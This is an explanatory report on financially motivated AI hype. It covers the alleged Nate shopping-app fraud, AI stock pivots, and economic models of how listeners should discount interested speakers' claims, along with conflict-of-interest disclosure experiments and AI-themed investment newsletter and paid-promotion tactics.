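# Financially motivated hype and public beliefs about AI capabilities

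## What financially motivated AI hype is and who gains from it

Financially motivated AI hype is the practice of overstating what artificial intelligence does or will soon do because the person making or spreading the claim profits when others believe it. Some stock promoters and start-up founders do this, and critics accuse the leading AI developers of it too. People have used the field's name to sell it from the beginning. John McCarthy coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract money for a summer workshop, as LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni recount in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026). Deciding which claims count as hype is harder than defining it, since people also make money from true claims.

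The shopping app Nate is a fairly clear case of financially motivated AI hype, if prosecutors are right. Albert Saniger founded the company in about 2018 and told investors that the app could "transact online without human intervention". The user tapped once, and AI supposedly chose the size, entered the billing and shipping details and confirmed the order. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that the real automation rate was effectively zero. Prosecutors say that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed purchases by hand, while Saniger raised more than $40 million, partly on the basis of his claims about AI. These allegations come from an indictment, which is not proof of guilt.

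Nate's claim counts as financially motivated hype because it exaggerated the facts, money depended on investors believing it, and that money is the most likely reason for the exaggeration. Prosecutors say the claim was false, but that alone doesn't make it financially motivated, since people often say false things about technology without being paid to. The claim also had some basis. Nate had bought some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, and prosecutors acknowledged in the indictment, which The National (2025) quotes, that automation "was always the goal".

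### A definition and some hard cases

A claim about AI is financially motivated hype if it overstates what AI can do, the speaker gains when people believe it, and that gain influenced the claim. The gain influenced the claim if, without the money, the speaker would have claimed less, checked more carefully or kept quiet. The philosopher Adriana Placani defines AI hype more broadly, as the misrepresentation and over-inflation of what AI can do and how well it does it, regardless of motive. Including motive makes the definition more useful for judging sources but harder to apply, because outsiders can see that a speaker owns shares but not how owning them affected the speaker's judgement.

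A founder who sincerely believes in a product that doesn't work can still be hyping it. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, argues that people can hype without meaning to mislead anyone, and gives the example of a stem cell trial in eighteen stroke patients. The trial could test only safety, but the researchers and the press focused on a patient who had left a wheelchair and walked. The founder's claims are financially motivated hype if the prospect of money affected the belief itself, for example by making it easy to postpone an experiment that might give an unwelcome result, but not if the founder would have made the same mistake with nothing at stake.

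A paid promoter who accurately describes what an AI system does today is not engaging in hype, because the claim overstates nothing. Forecasts, however, should be judged by the evidence available when they were made. Someone who calls a breakthrough certain when the evidence supports a one-in-five chance has overstated the case, even if the breakthrough arrives on time. This distinction matters a lot for AI, where fast progress can make a careless prediction come true.

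An enthusiast who exaggerates what AI can do, but isn't paid to and owns no shares in the companies being hyped, is hyping AI in the everyday sense but falls outside the definition. Many enthusiasts, though, are repeating a sales pitch that someone else wrote for money, and that pitch is financially motivated even if the enthusiast is not.

Last, a claim can be true and still mislead. Intemann discusses "implicit" hype, where the exaggeration comes from leaving things out. News stories about athletes who had platelet-rich plasma injections mostly didn't state that the treatment worked for sports injuries, but they also didn't mention how little evidence there was that it did. Similarly, an AI company might announce that its system completed a difficult task and omit the nineteen attempts that failed. The announcement would be accurate, but listeners would come away believing the product was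 reliable. This should count as overstatement, because what matters is the belief a reasonable listener takes away.

Intemann adds that how much exaggeration is too much depends on the audience and on the consequences of being wrong. Expert reviewers can allow for the optimism in a grant proposal, while a member of the public usually can't. Deciding what counts as overstatement is therefore partly a value judgement, although claiming automation when the actual rate is zero is overstatement by any standard. Intemann would also keep fraud separate from hype. This report treats fraud as the extreme end of hype, and the legal line between fraud and puffery (praise too vague to rely on) is a separate question.

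### Four claims that sound like one

Much of the disagreement about AI hype comes from failing to distinguish between what a system can do now, what it will do later, what it is worth commercially, and what the company's shares will return.

A company's software may write up doctors' notes as accurately as a trained typist, even if the company is wrong to forecast that it will run a clinic's whole back office in two years. The forecast could also come true and the business case still fail, because four competitors get there in the same month and the price drops to almost nothing. Or the business could do very well and its shareholders still lose money, because they bought at a price that only even better results would have justified.

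A similar gap has opened at the top of the industry. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sold shares to the public in late 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, down from an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). An investor who had paid a price based on the higher figure would have been down a quarter. Revenue doesn't settle the commercial question either. When Anthropic filed for the sale, Primack (2026) wrote in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that the AI giants needed more investment because their "massive revenue" was not keeping pace with their spending.

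A share can also pay off with almost nothing behind it. In April 2026 the shoe company Allbirds announced that it would become an AI computing business. It had no history in that line, and its shares rose about 600% that afternoon, as Wahba reported in *From wool sneakers to GPUs* (2026). Less than a day later they had fallen by as much as 31%, according to Complex's *Allbirds' AI Pivot Sent Its Stock Soaring*. Anyone who bought before the announcement and sold near the top made several times their money. Algorhythm, a former karaoke company, jumped more than 200% in one session after it announced a move into AI logistics, and Saifutdinova notes that it then lost about 70% from its peak. (A share that triples and then loses 70% ends up slightly below where it started.)

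AI companies sometimes blur the distinction between what a system can do and how much money it makes. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft set a benchmark for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of at least $100 billion in profits. AGI usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, and making that much profit is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to meet that definition.

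It helps to judge whether AI software works separately from whether AI shares are a good investment. A crash in the shares would be very weak evidence about whether the software works, and even if it does work, that is a weak reason to buy the shares.

### Who earns money from belief

A useful way to sort the interested speakers is to ask whether their money arrives before anyone can check the claim.

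Newsletter publishers can profit from hype even when it is wrong, because readers pay for investment ideas before knowing whether they are any good. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the publisher Agora and a subsidiary over a $1,000 report that promised inside information about a company. About a thousand customers bought it, according to The Banner, and The Daily Record (2026) notes that the tip was false. Those sales came to roughly $1 million, though a judge later ordered $1.5 million in penalties and restitution. Paid promoters similarly earn a fee for talking up a security, and they can keep the fee even if the product flops. US law requires them to disclose the payment.

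Start-ups raise money in funding rounds, often years before the product has to work. Exaggeration can hurt their investors, as it may have in the Nate case, but those who already hold a stake gain when the next investor believes it. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that venture capitalists explicitly encourage founders to overpromise for this reason. Listed companies gain through their share price instead, and many of them don't build AI. Wahba names Walmart and United Airlines among the companies that have promoted their use of AI to win favour on Wall Street.

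Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, have by far the most at stake. Anthropic's share sale and an accompanying private placement raised about $119.5 billion. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, and by December 2026 its target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion, reduced from a higher figure. At these valuations, doubts about a company's prospects can cost it a lot of money. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap". In a down round, a company raises money at a lower valuation than before. But these companies also sell products that customers use every day, and a customer can find out within an afternoon that a model doesn't do what was advertised. One would therefore expect the companies to exaggerate more about the future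 than the present.

Media outlets make money from attention, which frightening stories can attract as well as exciting ones. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, suggests that outlets may write alarming AI headlines to get views, but acknowledges that some journalists may not know better. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, takes as given that pessimistic stories about AI have done well and asks why.

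Critics have financial interests too. Some sell books or lectures, and short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, profit directly when the price falls. Intemann calls the pessimistic counterpart of hype "alarmism", the inappropriate exaggeration of risks and uncertainties. Hype and alarmism about AI are hard to separate, because a false warning that a model is dangerously powerful also overstates what the model can do, and could help to sell it. A critic who understates what AI can do is making a different error, and may be earning money from it. LaCroix and colleagues rely heavily on a book against AI hype by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna. The book's being for sale doesn't show that money shaped its argument, just as a developer's revenue doesn't show that money shaped the developer's claims.

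### What scholars think hype does

Researchers who study hype disagree about whether it is a defect. Those in the sociology of expectations, a field that examines how promises about technology affect its development, start from the observation that early hopes are usually disappointed. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, found that they are rarely proportionate to the results. But these researchers mainly study how the hopes affect development, which van Lente, Spitters and Peine, in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, call the "performative force" of expectations. A promise attracts money and people, the funders turn it into specific requirements, and the work that follows may bring about some of what was promised. Pollock and Williams, in a preview of their book *After Hype*, ask whether hype has become a kind of infrastructure for new technology.

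This argument has some merit, but only for forecasts, because belief in a future machine can attract the money needed to build it. It doesn't excuse a false statement about what a product does now, since belief can't change whether the product already works.

Belsunces Gonçalves is much more hostile, and distinguishes ordinary hype, which attaches to a product or a breakthrough and fades, from "deep hype". Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point, so nobody can check the promise and investment keeps flowing. AGI is the main example, with its disputed definition, vague uses and moving dates. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in 2024 of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has pointed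 to 2030. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that such shifts often reflect funding cycles. That would meet the influence condition, but a list of dates from different people doesn't establish that funding influenced them. The dates are also evidence against the theory, since people can check a forecast with a year attached. Belsunces Gonçalves also assumes from the outset that AGI is not technically feasible, and so treats these predictions as fictions. Anyone who doubts that assumption will treat them as forecasts, and the two sides will have to argue about the evidence.

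Words such as "reasoning", "agent" and "hallucination" have a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. Speakers can benefit from the everyday meaning and retreat to the technical one when challenged, which LaCroix and colleagues call "glosslighting". One of their examples is a well-known paper on getting language models to write out intermediate steps. The paper's title states that the method "elicits reasoning", but the text leaves open whether the network is "actually" reasoning. Glosslighting requires only a foreseeable misunderstanding, not an intention to deceive, so the term can cover true claims that mislead.

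LaCroix and colleagues' argument is weakest where it treats the everyday reading of a word as an exaggeration because the underlying process is statistical prediction of text. How a system works and what it can do are separate questions. If a model solves the problem, a listener who expected it to do so was right, whatever the process is called. Glosslighting is hype only when the word leads people to expect performance that the model doesn't deliver.

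### The complaint as an argument

Most public complaints about AI hype assert a harm as well as a falsehood. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, warns that overestimating AI exposes the public to dangerous technology and artificially narrows research. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, takes up Bender's complaint that overstatement gives people false perceptions of the technology's benefits. Laid out step by step, the reasoning goes like this:

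1. Money shapes claims: people who gain from belief in AI claim more for it than they otherwise would.
2. Claims shape beliefs: investors, voters and officials come to believe some of what they hear.
3. The resulting beliefs are less accurate than the ones people would have held without the promotion.
4. Forecasts and policy suffer, because forecasters and officials rely on those beliefs.

An exaggerated claim might move people closer to the truth if they start out underestimating what AI can do. Exposing a false claim can also lead people to underestimate AI. Matthew Podolsky, the acting US attorney who announced the Nate charges, said that such deception "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs". Intemann points out that hype can do harm even when it fools no one, because listeners who recognise and dismiss it may also stop trusting the same speakers when they are right.

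## How much an interested speaker's claim should count as evidence

A company can profit from the belief that its AI works and still have AI that works. Rejecting a claim because of its source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. In the Nate case, prosecutors relied on the app's alleged automation rate, not on the fact that Albert Saniger needed investors.

A speaker's motive matters when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on. A company that wants money is more likely to announce that a system works when it doesn't, so its announcement is weaker evidence, even though the motive doesn't make the system less likely to work. If the company also releases something outsiders can test, they can mostly ignore its motive and look at the results.

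### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the exact weight that a report deserves. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the report is worthless as evidence, because the listener was just as likely to hear it whether it was true or false.

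Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system can do some task, which is odds of 3 to 7. (All the numbers here are invented.) A neutral tester reports success 90% of the time if the system can do the task and 10% of the time if it can't. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a positive report raises the odds to 27 to 7, which is a 79% chance.

Now suppose the listener hears instead from the vendor, who claims success 95% of the time if the system can do the task and 60% of the time if it can't. The ratio is only about 1.6, so the claim raises the listener's estimate that the system can do the task from 30% to 40%. The claim is weak evidence only because the vendor would often make it even if the system couldn't do the task. When the system can do the task, the vendor is slightly more likely than the tester to report it.

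Ten news outlets then repeat the vendor's claim. If they copied the press release, the listener should stay at 40%, because they would have copied it whether or not the system worked. A listener who treats them as ten independent reports will multiply the odds by 1.6 ten times and end up about 98% sure. A single outlet that confirmed the claim with its own test, as reliable as the neutral tester's, would take the listener from 40% to 86%. The number of writers who tried a product is therefore a better guide to whether it works than the number of articles about it.

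If the vendor says nothing, the listener should lower their probability that the system works to about 5%. A vendor with a working system stays silent 5% of the time, compared with 40% for a vendor without one, so silence is much stronger evidence than the claim.

The starting figure matters as much as the discount. Someone who began at 70% and heard only the vendor's claim would end up at 79%, the same figure the more doubtful listener reached after a neutral test. Two careful people can therefore read the same press release and reach very different conclusions without either being gullible. AI has improved so quickly that a starting figure formed two years ago may be badly out of date, in which case a listener who discounts the claim correctly will still get the wrong answer.

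In practice nobody knows the 60% either. The best guide is how often similar claims from similar speakers have turned out to be false, which for the frontier developers means their own record. Penalties for false claims also make a vendor's claim stronger evidence. If fear of fraud charges or angry customers cut the 60% to 20%, the same claim would raise the listener's confidence to 67%.

### Cheap talk

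Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs nothing to make and nobody can verify it. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such talk can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and the two want somewhat different things. They found that the speaker can credibly convey a rough range but not an exact value, and that talk can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in one of the proofs and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

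In a simple version, a product's true quality is a score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. The buyer wants to guess the score as closely as possible, and the vendor wants the buyer to guess 10 points too high. The buyer can't rely on an exact score from the vendor. If the buyer took it literally, the vendor would add 10, the buyer would learn to subtract 10, and the vendor would then add more.

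Vendors can still convey some information honestly with two vague words. Suppose they call a product "weak" if it scores below 30 out of 100 and "strong" if it scores above. A buyer guesses the middle of the range, which is 15 for "weak" and 65 for "strong". A vendor whose true score is 30 would like the buyer to guess 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Vendors with lower scores prefer "weak", because 65 is further than 15 from the guess they want. The words are honest, but "strong" covers everything from 30 to 100. The more vendors want to exaggerate, the lower the cut-off falls. When they want buyers to overestimate the score by 25 points, the cut-off reaches zero and the words convey nothing.

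Most AI vendors are in a worse position than this, because they would like the buyer's guess to be as high as possible whatever the truth. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture makes the same contrast with a job applicant, whose claim to be a good employee isn't credible because anyone can make it. If lying had no downside, a vendor without a working system would always claim to have one. The worked example assumed that such a vendor keeps quiet 40% of the time, so lying must have some downside for it.

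Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a cost of lying to Sobel and Crawford's model, such as the risk of a penalty, the effort of faking the numbers or a dislike of lying. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost every speaker still exaggerates. Listeners expect this and adjust, so on average they aren't fooled, but they would underrate a speaker who told the truth. If everyone adds 10 points, listeners take an honest 70 for a 60. The best speakers can't exaggerate any further than the top claims, so they all end up making the same ones. Listeners then can't tell the excellent from the merely good, as seems to have happened with "state of the art" in AI.

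### Checkable facts and telling silences

Listeners can infer much more from an interested speaker's claim when the speaker can keep quiet but can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box of between zero and 100 apples. The seller may be vague about the number but may not say anything false. If the seller says there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said at least seven. If the seller says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller does best to reveal the number.

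Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is bad. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the results. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. The same assumption is a good one to make about a product launch that features five benchmark scores. However, Milgrom's buyer knows how many results exist, while readers of a launch announcement usually don't know whether the company ran five benchmarks or fifty. Milgrom mentions this kind of problem but doesn't solve it.

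Silence is strong evidence only if the speaker knows the answer, could easily prove it and would want to. Grossman warns that the result fails when disclosure is costly. An AI developer may not have run the test, or may be hiding a strong result from its rivals. Suppose that a vendor with a working system would announce it only half the time and a vendor without one would claim success 40% of the time. Silence would then lower the listener's estimate that the vendor has a working system from 30% to only 26%, rather than to 5%. So a small start-up that is raising money and never publishes an accuracy figure deserves a lot of suspicion, but a large laboratory's silence about an unreleased model is much weaker evidence.

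### Costly signals

A speaker who can't prove a claim may be able to support it by doing something that would take too much money, effort or time if the claim were false. Milgrom cites the economist Michael Spence's account of higher education, in which talented workers get degrees to show employers that they are talented. This works only if less talented workers need more effort or time to get a degree. If anyone with enough money could do the same thing, doing it shows only that the person has money.

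Warranties are a commercial example, because a vendor that charges only for tasks its AI completes gives up little if the system is reliable and loses a lot if it isn't. Grossman argues that when a seller could offer a full warranty and offers less, buyers should infer that the seller is trying to mislead them. But Grossman is also surprised that warranties aren't more common. For instance, people can buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sold them the burglar alarm. What the warranty covers also matters. A guarantee that purchases would go through might not have exposed Nate, because contractors allegedly completed them by hand.

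AI companies' huge spending on data centres is good evidence that somebody believes in the technology, and it should count against the idea that executives privately think it is worthless. But it is a weaker signal than it looks, because it can't show that the belief is correct and some of the money belongs to other people.

### Which AI claims can outsiders check?

Customers can test a released model themselves, so the vendor's 60% should be much lower for claims about it. A machine-checked proof is better still. It is written in a formal language, and a simple program confirms that each step follows from the last, so the speaker's honesty hardly matters. But the program can't confirm how the proof was found. If a company adds that its model found the proof alone on the first attempt, listeners have to trust the company or wait for someone to repeat the result with the same model.

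Benchmark scores are only partly checkable. Outsiders can rerun a public test on a released model, but the developer may have trained the model on the answers or chosen the settings that gave the highest score. A score for an unreleased model counts for little more than the developer's word unless an outside group had access to the model. Only someone who can see the company's records can check private automation rates, like Nate's.

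Statements such as "we are close to AGI" are mostly weak evidence, because the definition of AGI is disputed and the claim is hard to prove wrong. A forecast with a specific date is slightly better, but if it fails, the embarrassment may come years after the funding round. A company's warning that its own model is dangerous should also be judged by whether it can be checked, and listeners shouldn't dismiss it as marketing if they can test the behaviour behind it.

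### Do people discount correctly?

All these models assume that listeners understand the speaker's incentives and adjust for them. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) tested this assumption on the stock market in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*. Analysts at investment banks tend to recommend shares too favorably, especially when their own bank is helping the company sell its shares. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites research showing that "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" by about 6 to 1 in the early 1990s and 50 to 1 by the end of the decade. When "sell" recommendations are that rare, an investor should probably treat "hold" as "sell".

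Using a database of trades on the New York Stock Exchange, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that large traders sold after analysts recommended "hold" and showed no unusual reaction to a "buy". Large traders also discounted positive recommendations more heavily when the analyst's bank had a stake in the stock's sale. Small traders bought after a "buy", did nothing after a "hold" and did not distinguish between analysts with and without this conflict. Their portfolios earned abnormally low returns as a result. The version published in 2007, *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, adds that large traders did buy after a "strong buy", so they discounted recommendations rather than ignoring them.

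The study's main weakness is that it used the size of a trade to guess who was behind it, and big funds sometimes split their orders into small ones. But that would make the groups look more alike, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The difference could also have a cause other than naivety, because finding out which bank is selling which shares takes time and may not be worth the trouble for someone investing a few thousand dollars.

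Telling people about a conflict of interest can make matters worse, according to *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Yet disclosure is the obvious remedy, and *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) describes it as the one constant in nearly all policies on conflicts of interest.

Their experiment had 147 students estimate the value of coins in six jars. Some students acted as advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others, the listeners, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and made an estimate, earning more the closer they got. Some advisers also earned more when the listener's estimate was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when it was too high. Advisers with a conflict suggested $20.16 on average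 when it was hidden and $24.16 when a note in large type disclosed it. With disclosure, listeners discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, an increase that wasn't statistically significant, and their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

Cain acknowledges a flaw in this design. Almost everyone underestimated the value of the jars, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth by accident. Listeners whose adviser had an undisclosed conflict did about as well as those whose adviser had no conflict, who were off by $5.25 on average. Discounting AI claims heavily could similarly make people less accurate if they start out underestimating what AI can do.

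A follow-up with 261 people fixed the problem by using four Pittsburgh houses, which people could value more accurately. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Each listener kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand.

| Average per house | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | about $202,000 | $203,000 | $204,000 |
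| Adviser's suggestion | about $204,000 | $236,000 | $255,000 |
| Listener's estimate | about $203,000 | $221,000 | $230,000 |
| Listener's earnings | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

This time listeners did discount significantly more when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to offset the worse advice. Their estimates weren't significantly higher than with a hidden conflict, but they earned over a third less. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected listeners to discount, much as in Kartik's model, or because they felt less guilty when the listener "has been warned". Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later examined both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

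Even an explicit warning about the direction of the bias may not help. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the figure came from someone trying to make them answer too high. The students' answers shifted strongly in the direction of the figure they saw, and the warnings made no significant difference. Cain lists the experiment as not yet written up, so it deserves less weight than the others.

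Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three sets of later experiments with results more favorable to disclosure. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, as did Sah when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. But Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still backfire and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

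Cain and Banker reply that the favourable experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for example, knew the true value to within a narrow range, so feedback often exposed an estimate outside that range as a lie. Real advisers can usually say that they believed their advice. Cain helped to design the original experiments and so has a stake in this argument, but readers can check it for themselves, and it seems mostly right. Still, advisers with a disclosed conflict in the original house experiment knowingly exaggerated, suggesting prices about $50,000 above their own private estimates. They were protected because listeners couldn't prove it.

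Disclosure and reputation will probably restrain AI companies' forecasts less than they restrain claims about released products, because a company whose five-year forecast fails can say it was sincere, and often nobody will be able to show otherwise.

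## Paid newsletters and stock promotions that sell AI

Investment newsletters mostly sell forecasts, and readers have to pay before they find out what the forecast is. On 9 June 2026, the city of Baltimore sued the publisher Agora, the newsletter group MarketWise and several executives and editors. MarketWise is a listed company, but Agora's holding company controls at least 43% of the votes. The Mayor and City Council of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) gives a detailed account of how the selling works and accuses all the defendants of deceiving customers, especially older ones. These are allegations, and Agora disputes them.

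The pitches that the city describes mostly concern cancer cures, supplements and secret government funds, and none is about AI. But MarketWise owns InvestorPlace and Chaikin Analytics, which have both used the same kind of video to sell tips on AI stocks.

### The sales process

According to the city, a sale begins with a targeted advertisement on Facebook, TikTok, Yahoo Finance or a similar site, often placed among news stories to look like one of them. Clicking on it usually opens an "advertorial", an advertisement written like a news article, in which a supposed expert hints at something that the government or an industry is hiding. A link then leads to a video of about 45 minutes, which viewers typically can't fast-forward. The speaker gives out information gradually but withholds the key detail, such as the name of the stock. At the end a button appears, and the viewer has to buy a subscription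 to learn it.

The first subscription typically costs about $100, often less after a "limited-time" discount. Buyers then receive more than a dozen emails a day, with links to more videos selling newsletters and "clubs" that can cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. One MarketWise customer, who bought 11 times, complained that each purchase led to another idea "with the name withheld" and another subscription to pay for.

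The city also alleges that much of the urgency is fake. Many of the advertisements have a countdown clock that restarts whenever the customer reloads the page. Agora's in-house marketing manual, the *Big Black Book*, advises copywriters whose product isn't better than the competition to "at least make it seem better". The copywriters, who often have no training in finance, write the words that the experts speak.

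A former Agora marketing employee, whom the city's complaint quotes without a name, said that the company loses between $150 and $500 on each new customer and makes large profits on the expensive programmes. If an upgrade costs $5,000, and ignoring the cost of providing it, the company would break even when between 3% and 10% of new customers bought one. MarketWise's annual report for 2025 makes this look achievable, since 30% of its paid subscribers had spent more than $5,000. (The share among all new customers is probably lower, because people who cancel early drop out of the count.)

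An AI stock advertisement can make money even if almost everyone who sees it finds it ridiculous, because the publisher only needs the few people who will go on to spend thousands. So the number of these advertisements online is poor evidence of how many people believe them.

The audience is large, but outsiders can't determine its exact size. Agora has claimed more than three million paid subscribers, while its administrative arm puts the number at more than 2.2 million, plus over 100 million free readers a day. MarketWise has claimed 3.3 million subscribers, but its annual report lists just over two million, of whom 374,163 pay. MarketWise (2026) reported 381,000 paid subscribers and 2.0 million active free subscribers in its results for early 2026. The lower figures are safer to use, because companies gain from looking popular and face more serious consequences for misleading their shareholders.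 None of these figures shows how many people saw a pitch about AI.

Agora's president, Jules Bonner, told The Daily Record that the company was "stunned" by the lawsuit and saw constitutional problems with it, including under the First Amendment. Its lawyers have since asked the court to dismiss the case. According to The Banner, they argue that the city hasn't identified any Baltimore resident who was harmed, that its consumer protection ordinance covers only residents, and that a one-year time limit rules out many of the claims. These arguments don't depend on whether the account of the sales process is accurate. Agora also denies that its marketing is predatory, and says that a company built on unhappy customers wouldn't survive for nearly five decades. MarketWise didn't respond to The Banner's request for comment. The city was still pursuing the case on 26 August 2026, when Fenton (2026)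 reported in *City Hall has an Agora expert* that Baltimore's ethics director had worked for Agora for 20 years.

In a letter to The Banner, Agora's founder, Bill Bonner, defends the companies as selling ideas from "the far rim of permissible opinion" and credits them with recommending Amazon and Nvidia before they became giants. This may well be true, and a reader who bought Nvidia early and held it would have made a large profit from AI. But the city counts more than 300 Agora publications a year, and a group that recommends so many stocks will pick some big winners by luck. To judge the advice, readers would need the full list of recommendations, including the ones that lost money.

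### Two pitches for AI stocks

Truth in Advertising, an American consumer watchdog, has examined a video in which Eric Fry of InvestorPlace promises to put viewers "on the right side of the wealth gap". Fry warns that the AI revolution will make inequality worse, and offers reports on which AI stocks to buy and avoid. The reports supposedly give readers several chances to make up to ten times their money. According to Truth in Advertising's *InvestorPlace*, getting the "completely free" reports requires a $49-a-year subscription to Fry's newsletter.

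The video's main attraction is "Project Omega", which Fry attributes to Elon Musk. Fry quotes a Forbes article as saying that Musk's project is "set to unleash the greatest profit engine in history". The article mentions neither Musk nor Project Omega, and the subject of the original sentence was "AI and machine learning". Fry's version puts the project's name in square brackets, which mark substituted words, but leaves Musk's name outside them, as if Forbes had printed it.

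A viewer who trusts the quotation will believe that Musk has a particular AI project, that it is nearly ready, and that Forbes has looked into it. The first two are beliefs about AI progress, and the quotation supports neither. However, the original sentence was also a bold forecast, and Fry's misquotation doesn't make that forecast less likely to come true. The misquotation also isn't evidence against the warning about inequality, which people with nothing to sell make too. A viewer who spots the trick should disregard the video and return to their earlier views about AI.

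The video pitch for Chaikin's Power Gauge, a stock-rating system, contains even less about AI. Marc Chaikin, a former Wall Street trader, says that the system's "perfectly timed" ratings will determine whether investors "ride this AI wave" to extraordinary profits or get "blown up in a fast-moving bubble". He cites six successful predictions about "AI-related" companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. The video also offers one free AI stock tip, the data storage company Pure Storage, but doesn't explain why it is a good AI stock to buy now, as Truth in Advertising's *The Power Gauge by Chaikin Analytics* notes.

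In its fine print, Chaikin Analytics admits that its ideas are sometimes wrong and that "more frequently" its timing is off, which is hard to reconcile with perfectly timed ratings. It also warns customers not to base any investment decision solely on what it publishes. An introductory subscription costs $49 and renews at $199 a year unless the customer cancels. The company told Truth in Advertising that "over ten years of independent research" and successful real-world performance support the system, and that customers should use it to speed up their own research rather than replace it. It also said that its order forms state the renewal terms and that it sends a reminder before charging anyone. The company's response reasonably addresses the complaint about renewals but not the one about timing.

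Chaikin tells viewers that AI companies' shares may soar or collapse and that they need help to tell which, but he tells them almost nothing about what AI systems can do. The pitch would work equally well if AI progress stopped tomorrow, because customers who fear a crash need ratings as much as those who expect a boom. It could make some viewers more sceptical about AI, because a man selling AI stock picks uses the word "bubble".

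Both videos are mainly about investment returns. They contain a little forecasting and no checkable claim about what an existing system can do. Someone who concludes from them that AI is overrated makes much the same mistake as someone who subscribes, because both treat a sales pitch for shares as information about the technology.

### When the company pays for the praise

MarketWise and Agora get their newsletter income from readers. Other promoters take money from the company whose shares they praise, which makes them less trustworthy. A newsletter that depends on renewals has some reason to pick good stocks, even if its advertisements exaggerate, while a promoter on a fixed fee has much less.

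Section 17(b) of the US Securities Act of 1933 requires anyone who publicises a security in return for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer to disclose the payment and the amount. The requirement applies even if everything in the promotion is true. It doesn't apply to a newsletter that takes money only from its readers, or to someone who exaggerates what AI can do without discussing a security.

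Readers of a newsletter that takes no money from companies still need to know which stocks its publisher owns. The SEC's *Investor Alert* warns about scalping, in which a publisher recommends a stock it owns to push up the price, then sells its shares to readers who are buying. It also tells investors to distrust vague disclosures, such as that a newsletter "may receive compensation" from time to time, because they leave out who paid, how much and in what form. Even a specific disclosure doesn't prove honesty, since fraudsters sometimes include one to look legitimate.

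Disclosures can also disappear before they reach the reader. In June 2021 the news site Benzinga published an enthusiastic story about Alfi, a Florida company that sold facial recognition software for advertising. Alfi had been paying Benzinga to promote it, which Benzinga disclosed in a small notice on its own version. Yahoo republished the story without the notice. Caleb Pershan of the Columbia Journalism Review found more than a hundred such stories on better-known sites over six months. Benzinga blamed an algorithm. Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia, told Pershan that the duty to disclose falls on whoever first puts the information into the market, so it is less clear what a site that republishes it owes its readers.

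Alfi had gone public at $3.75 a share and fallen as low as $2.41 before the promotion. On 22 June its shares were above $16, and by mid-October they had fallen to around $6. The articles may not account for all of the rise, because Benzinga pointed out that Alfi had been buying back its own shares, which would also have raised the price.

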